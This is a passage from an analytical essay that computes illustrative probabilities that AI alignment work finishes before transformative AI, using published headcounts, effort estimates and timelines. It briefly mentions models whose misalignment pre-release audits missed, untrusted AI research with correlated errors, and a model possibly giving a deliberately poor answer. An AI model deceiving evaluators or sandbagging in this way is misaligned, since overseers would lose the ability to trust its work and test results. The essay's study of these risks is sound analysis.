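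The discount for untrusted work depends on whether errors are independent. If half of the extra work in the tenfold surge is worthless, the surge amounts to 5.5 times the ordinary rate and P is 51%. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe may all rely on one false assumption. If errors are perfectly correlated, either all of the extra work is sound or none of it is. With a 50% chance of each, P is the average of 58% and 36%, or 47%.

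Testing the AI systems first may not show which case applies. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. A forecaster who relied on those audits would have had no reason to discount research done by those models.

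## The calculation with inputs published in 2025 and 2026

The baseline example uses invented inputs, but people have published estimates of every quantity in it. With those estimates, the completion probability, P, ranges from 8% to 99%. None of the sources published the values of P in this section, which are calculated from their estimates and are not forecasts.

### How many people do the work

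The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's 2025 analysis of the field's growth, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls the best individual source it found. He listed 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety, 67 of them still active, and estimated that they employ the equivalent of about 600 full-time people. They study the inner workings of AI models, the safety of language models, and ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

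McAleese guessed intuitively how many staff each organisation had after looking at its website, LinkedIn pages and research output. His count leaves out people at large AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had risen from one edition to the next, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. His figures for early years are probably too high, because he assumed that every organisation has always been its present size.

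Counts for 2026 are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people who work on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Some of them probably do safety work other than alignment research.

McAleese's data fit annual growth of 21% in technical staff. His previous estimate of 300 people in 2022 implies 26%. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, put growth at about 25%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses 20%.

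Future growth could be quite different. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, several times the number of technical staff McAleese counted. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that the field has enough candidates and mentors but lacks money for hiring. Organisations that hire researchers instead report a shortage of experienced people to supervise newcomers. More money would raise growth quickly if the main obstacle is funding, but slowly if it is supervision.

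### How much work people have done so far

If a field has always grown at a steady rate, its total effort to date is its current yearly effort divided by its continuous growth rate. Adding a year's growth to McAleese's technical count gives about 730 people in October 2026. Growth of 21% a year is a continuous rate of 0.19, so the total is 730 / 0.19, or about 3,800 researcher-years of technical work.

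*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses a wider definition that includes academics, independent researchers and anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, counted as a fraction of a person. Its author asked several language models for estimates. Claude's ranges ran from 3,800 to 12,600 person-years when it started from McAleese's data, while ChatGPT's highest range was 12,000 to 26,000. The author found no clear reason for the gap and considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a poor answer.

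The post combines the lowest and highest figures into a range of 3,600 to 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. With growth of 20% a year, cumulative effort is then

E(t) = 10,000 × 1.2^t

where t is the number of years from October 2026. This implies that about 1,800 full-time equivalents work on alignment and safety now. McAleese's combined count, with a year's growth, comes to about 1,300, so 1,800 is plausible for a wider definition.

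### How much work alignment needs

The evidence on the required effort, D, is much weaker. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how much labour the marks on Chris Olah's chart of alignment's possible difficulty represent. The next table breaks down those estimates and shows when alignment effort would reach those levels.

| Work | Person-years | Multiple of alignment effort so far | Alignment effort reaches it in |
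|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, without boiler inspectors | 2,600–9,500 | 0.3–1 | already reached |
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 1.5–3 | 2028–2032 |
| Rocketry before the American space programme | 89,000–119,000 | 9–12 | 2038–2040 |
| All rocketry to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 330–370 | 2058–2059 |

Not all of these person-years are researcher-years. Boiler inspectors did about two thirds of the work on steam-engine safety. The scientists and engineers who developed thermodynamics, safety valves and building codes needed fewer than 10,000 person-years, about what alignment has already had. (The low ends of the separate estimates add up to 12,600 rather than the 15,000 in the post, but this hardly matters at such precision.)

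The Apollo figure needs a larger correction. It covers all of rocketry, not only safety, and 3.2 to 3.6 million of its person-years come from the space programme of 1958 to 1972, which built and flew rockets as well as designing them. If we assume, only for illustration, that a tenth of the programme's labour was research, the total falls to between 410,000 and 480,000 researcher-years.

The next mark on the chart is the P versus NP problem. The post estimates that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it in 55 years and that solving it will take 6,000 to 60,000 in total, which is consistent with the problem being 10 to 50% solved, an admittedly arbitrary range. By this measure P versus NP is no harder than steam-engine safety, but it belongs further up the chart because few people can work on it and hiring more would help little. If the same is true of alignment, researcher-years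 are the wrong unit for measuring its difficulty.

The author expects alignment to take more work than steam-engine safety and probably less than Apollo. This suggests a log-uniform distribution from 15,000 to 3,700,000.

The author's guesses that the field is about 10% done, and not yet 40%, give another range. If the 10,000 person-years so far are 10% of the work, D is 100,000, and if they are less than 40%, D is above 25,000. A log-uniform distribution from 25,000 to 400,000 fits both guesses, with a median of 100,000. The upper limit is four times the median only because the lower limit is a quarter of it.

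Other published guesses are even less direct. McAleese compared AI safety with past technical projects and concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. Three thousand people working for ten years would contribute 30,000 researcher-years, which is the top of the steam-engine range. The London group behind Apart Research's calculation expected a solution in 2037, when the effort curve above reaches about 70,000 researcher-years.

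Olah's chart of Anthropic's beliefs has its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one near "impossible". A single range can't represent both peaks. If the smaller peak held a quarter of the probability, every value of P in the results below would fall by a quarter.

So the case for any range of D rests on a language model's rough estimates of two historical projects and one person's intuition about how far alignment has come. The post acknowledges this and invites readers to prove it wrong. Nobody has broken alignment into tasks and estimated the labour each would take.

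### When the deadline falls

The timelines in the next table don't all date the same event, and none of them dates transformative AI exactly.

| Timeline | Event | Middle half of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Weakly general AI | September 2026 to November 2029 | September 2027 |
| Middle | General AI, 2026 forecast | March 2028 to October 2036 | November 2030 |
| Later | General AI, October 2025 forecast | October 2028 to June 2045 | June 2033 |
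| Slow | General or superintelligent AI, 5 to 20 years from now | 2035 to 2043 | 2039 |

The fast and middle timelines come from Metaculus, which defines "weakly general AI" by the set of tests that Apart Research used as its deadline and "general AI" by a stricter standard. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general AI question on the play-money betting site Manifold, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio. The full criteria also include robotic abilities, so a system that transforms science and the economy entirely through software might arrive before "general AI" does.

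The October 2025 forecast appeared alongside a related Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The forecast gives later dates than the middle timeline, but it is still current because opinion has since moved back towards those dates. By late July 2026, the Metaculus medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI.

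The slow timeline comes from *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, which states a personal assumption of "maybe 5–20 years". The calculation spreads the probability evenly over that period, so this timeline, unlike the Metaculus forecasts, gives no chance of arrival in the first five years.

The table leaves out the AI Futures Project's simulation because it dates a superhuman coder, which is only a step towards transformative AI.

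The calculation fits a lognormal distribution to each Metaculus forecast and divides it into ten equally likely arrival dates for use in the formula. For the middle timeline, these are 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4, 3.4, 4.9, 7.1, 10.6, 17.8 and 42 years from now. Their average falls in late 2035, close to the 2036 date that Manifold traders expected, so the long tail is roughly consistent with the traders' forecast.

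A quarter of the fast timeline's probability lay before 23 September 2026. The calculation assumes that no system has met the criteria yet, so it removes that quarter and rescales the rest. The new median is in mid-2028, about where the Metaculus median had moved by July.

### The results

Here is the full working for the middle timeline with D between the steam engine and Apollo. The range from 15,000 to 3,700,000 has a log-width of ln(247), or 5.51. If transformative AI arrives in 7.1 years, cumulative effort is 10,000 × 1.2^7.1, or about 36,500. The chance that this is enough is ln(36,500 / 15,000) / 5.51, which is 16%. Doing the same for all ten dates and averaging gives

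P = (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 28 + 52 + 100) / 10 = 21%

The next table gives P for each combination of timeline and required effort. As before, these figures are arithmetic and not forecasts. They treat D and the arrival date as independent and leave out research by AI systems.

| Timeline | Steam engine (15,000–30,000) | About 10% done (25,000–400,000) | Steam engine to Apollo (15,000–3,700,000) |
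|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: weakly general AI | 27% | 10% | 8% |
| Middle: general AI, 2026 | 51% | 23% | 21% |
| Later: general AI, October 2025 | 62% | 37% | 33% |
| Slow: 5 to 20 years | 99% | 49% | 34% |

With the July 2026 median for general AI and the spread of the middle timeline, the three figures are 61, 32 and 28%.

The last two columns are close on the three Metaculus timelines, although the median of D is 100,000 in one and about 236,000 in the other. The wider range gives a 9% chance that D is below 25,000, which the narrower range rules out. These low values raise the chance of finishing in time if transformative AI arrives early, which offsets much of the effect of the wider range's longer upper tail. The slow timeline has no early arrivals, so the upper tail has more effect and the columns differ by 15 percentage points.

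*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* concludes that the work will "very likely not" be done in time, while the bottom row gives 49% for a later deadline, using the timeline and the guess about D from that post. The post's target is to solve alignment in five years. Cumulative effort by then is just under 25,000, the lowest value of D in that column, so P is zero at exactly five years. If arrival is equally likely at any time between five and 20 years, the field gets an average of seven and a half more years, and P rises to 49%.

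Almost half of the 21% in the worked example comes from the last of the ten dates, which is 42 years away. Without that date, P would be 12%. Growth of 20% a year for 42 years would produce a workforce of nearly four million, which is hard to believe, but P depends far less on that growth than on whether the late arrival dates are realistic. If the field stopped growing after 20 years, at about 70,000 people, it would still have an 88% chance of finishing within 42 years, and P would fall by only about one point.

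A much slower timeline gives a higher P. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in mid-2050, P would be 71% even for the widest range of D.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 21% case and changes one input at a time, using the range of published estimates for each.

| Input | Range | P | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required effort | Apollo alone to the steam engine alone | 7% to 51% | 44 points |
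| Timeline | fast to slow | 8% to 34% | 26 points |
| Effort so far | 3,600 to 27,000 person-years | 14% to 28% | 14 points |
| Growth of the field | 20% to 25% a year | 21% to 23% | 2 points |

(The Apollo figure uses the full lognormal curve because ten dates are too coarse for it. The 28% excludes values of D below 27,000.)

Required effort, the input with the least evidence behind it, comes first because its published values differ by a factor of more than 200. If alignment takes as much effort as Apollo, the field needs 32 years to finish at 20% growth and ends with more than 600,000 people, compared with about 400,000 for Apollo. P is then the probability that transformative AI takes more than 32 years to arrive.

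Much of the difference between timelines comes from which event they date. Forecasters on the October 2025 page for Anthony's question also predicted the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Their median was 32.8 months, with the middle half of forecasts between 9 and 135 months. Adding 32.8 months to every date in the fast timeline raises P from 8% to 14%. In April 2022, the median forecast for this gap on Metaculus was just under six months, so the choice of event would have made almost no difference.

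Effort so far matters less than its wide range suggests, because a 7.5-fold difference is only about three doublings. But it has to count the same kinds of work as D. Someone who counts only technical research should start from 3,800 researcher-years and remove boiler inspectors and rocket assembly from the comparisons. With D log-uniform from 3,800 to 480,000, the probability on the middle timeline is 28%. If effort so far were set to 3,800 but D were left at 15,000 to 3,700,000, the probability would be about half that.

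Growth comes last because the table varies only estimates of past growth, which roughly agree. Future growth could matter about as much as the timeline. If the field stopped growing now, P would fall to 8%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* proposes raising growth to 50% a year. If the field grew that fast for five years and then returned to 20%, P would be 27%. If it grew that fast indefinitely, P would be 32%, but the field would have more than two million people after 18 years.

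In 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected AI safety researchers to publish fewer papers between 2026 and 2031 than in the previous five years. The essay called a slowdown implausible and suggested that changes in terminology might explain the forecast, since the question counted only papers that met fixed criteria. The number of papers is a weak measure of progress because researchers don't publish everything.

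Better evidence could also help some of the four inputs more than others. A careful survey could settle the headcount within months. Listing the problems researchers must solve to finish alignment, and estimating the labour for each, would narrow the range for D and affect P far more than the survey would.

### Direct forecasts

The direct forecasts on Metaculus have a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%, much lower than these results. They are for solving the control problem before weakly general AI arrives, so the comparable row is the fast timeline, where P is between 8 and 27%.

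A belief that alignment is very hard doesn't fully explain the gap. If D were certain to be as large as Apollo, the fast timeline would still give nearly 2%, because of the small chance that AI takes more than three decades. To get 1% with the widest range of D, a forecaster would have to believe there is about an 87% chance that no amount of ordinary research would be enough. To get the mean of 4.5%, that chance would only have to be about 40%.

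Forecasters may also have had a stricter event in mind. Metaculus requires public evidence that the problem is solved, while the formula counts alignment as finished once the necessary work is done, even if nobody can prove it. Metaculus would also count a solution found after AGI but before superintelligence as a failure, even though it might still come in time to prevent a disaster. In 2022 the essay treated this period as too short to matter. At nearly three years, it could be long enough to finish the work, especially if AI systems help.

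Shorter timelines explain part of the fall in the forecast, which was 10% in April 2022. With the widest range of D, switching from the October 2025 timeline to the fast one lowers P from 33% to 8%, a factor of about four, while the forecast fell by a factor of ten. Forecasters may also have become more pessimistic about the alignment problem itself, or different people may have answered.

Ten traders in the betting market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* put a much higher probability on a related event. They gave a 35% chance that, a year after AGI arrives, leading researchers and leading AI systems will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The market is void if AGI doesn't arrive by 2050. It allows an extra year in which AGI can do some of the research, and it requires agreement on a plan rather than completed work. The market's creator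 also intends to have three AI systems judge whether the plan is safe and how widely experts agree on it. If those systems are wrong about what is safe, the market could pay out while alignment remains unsolved.
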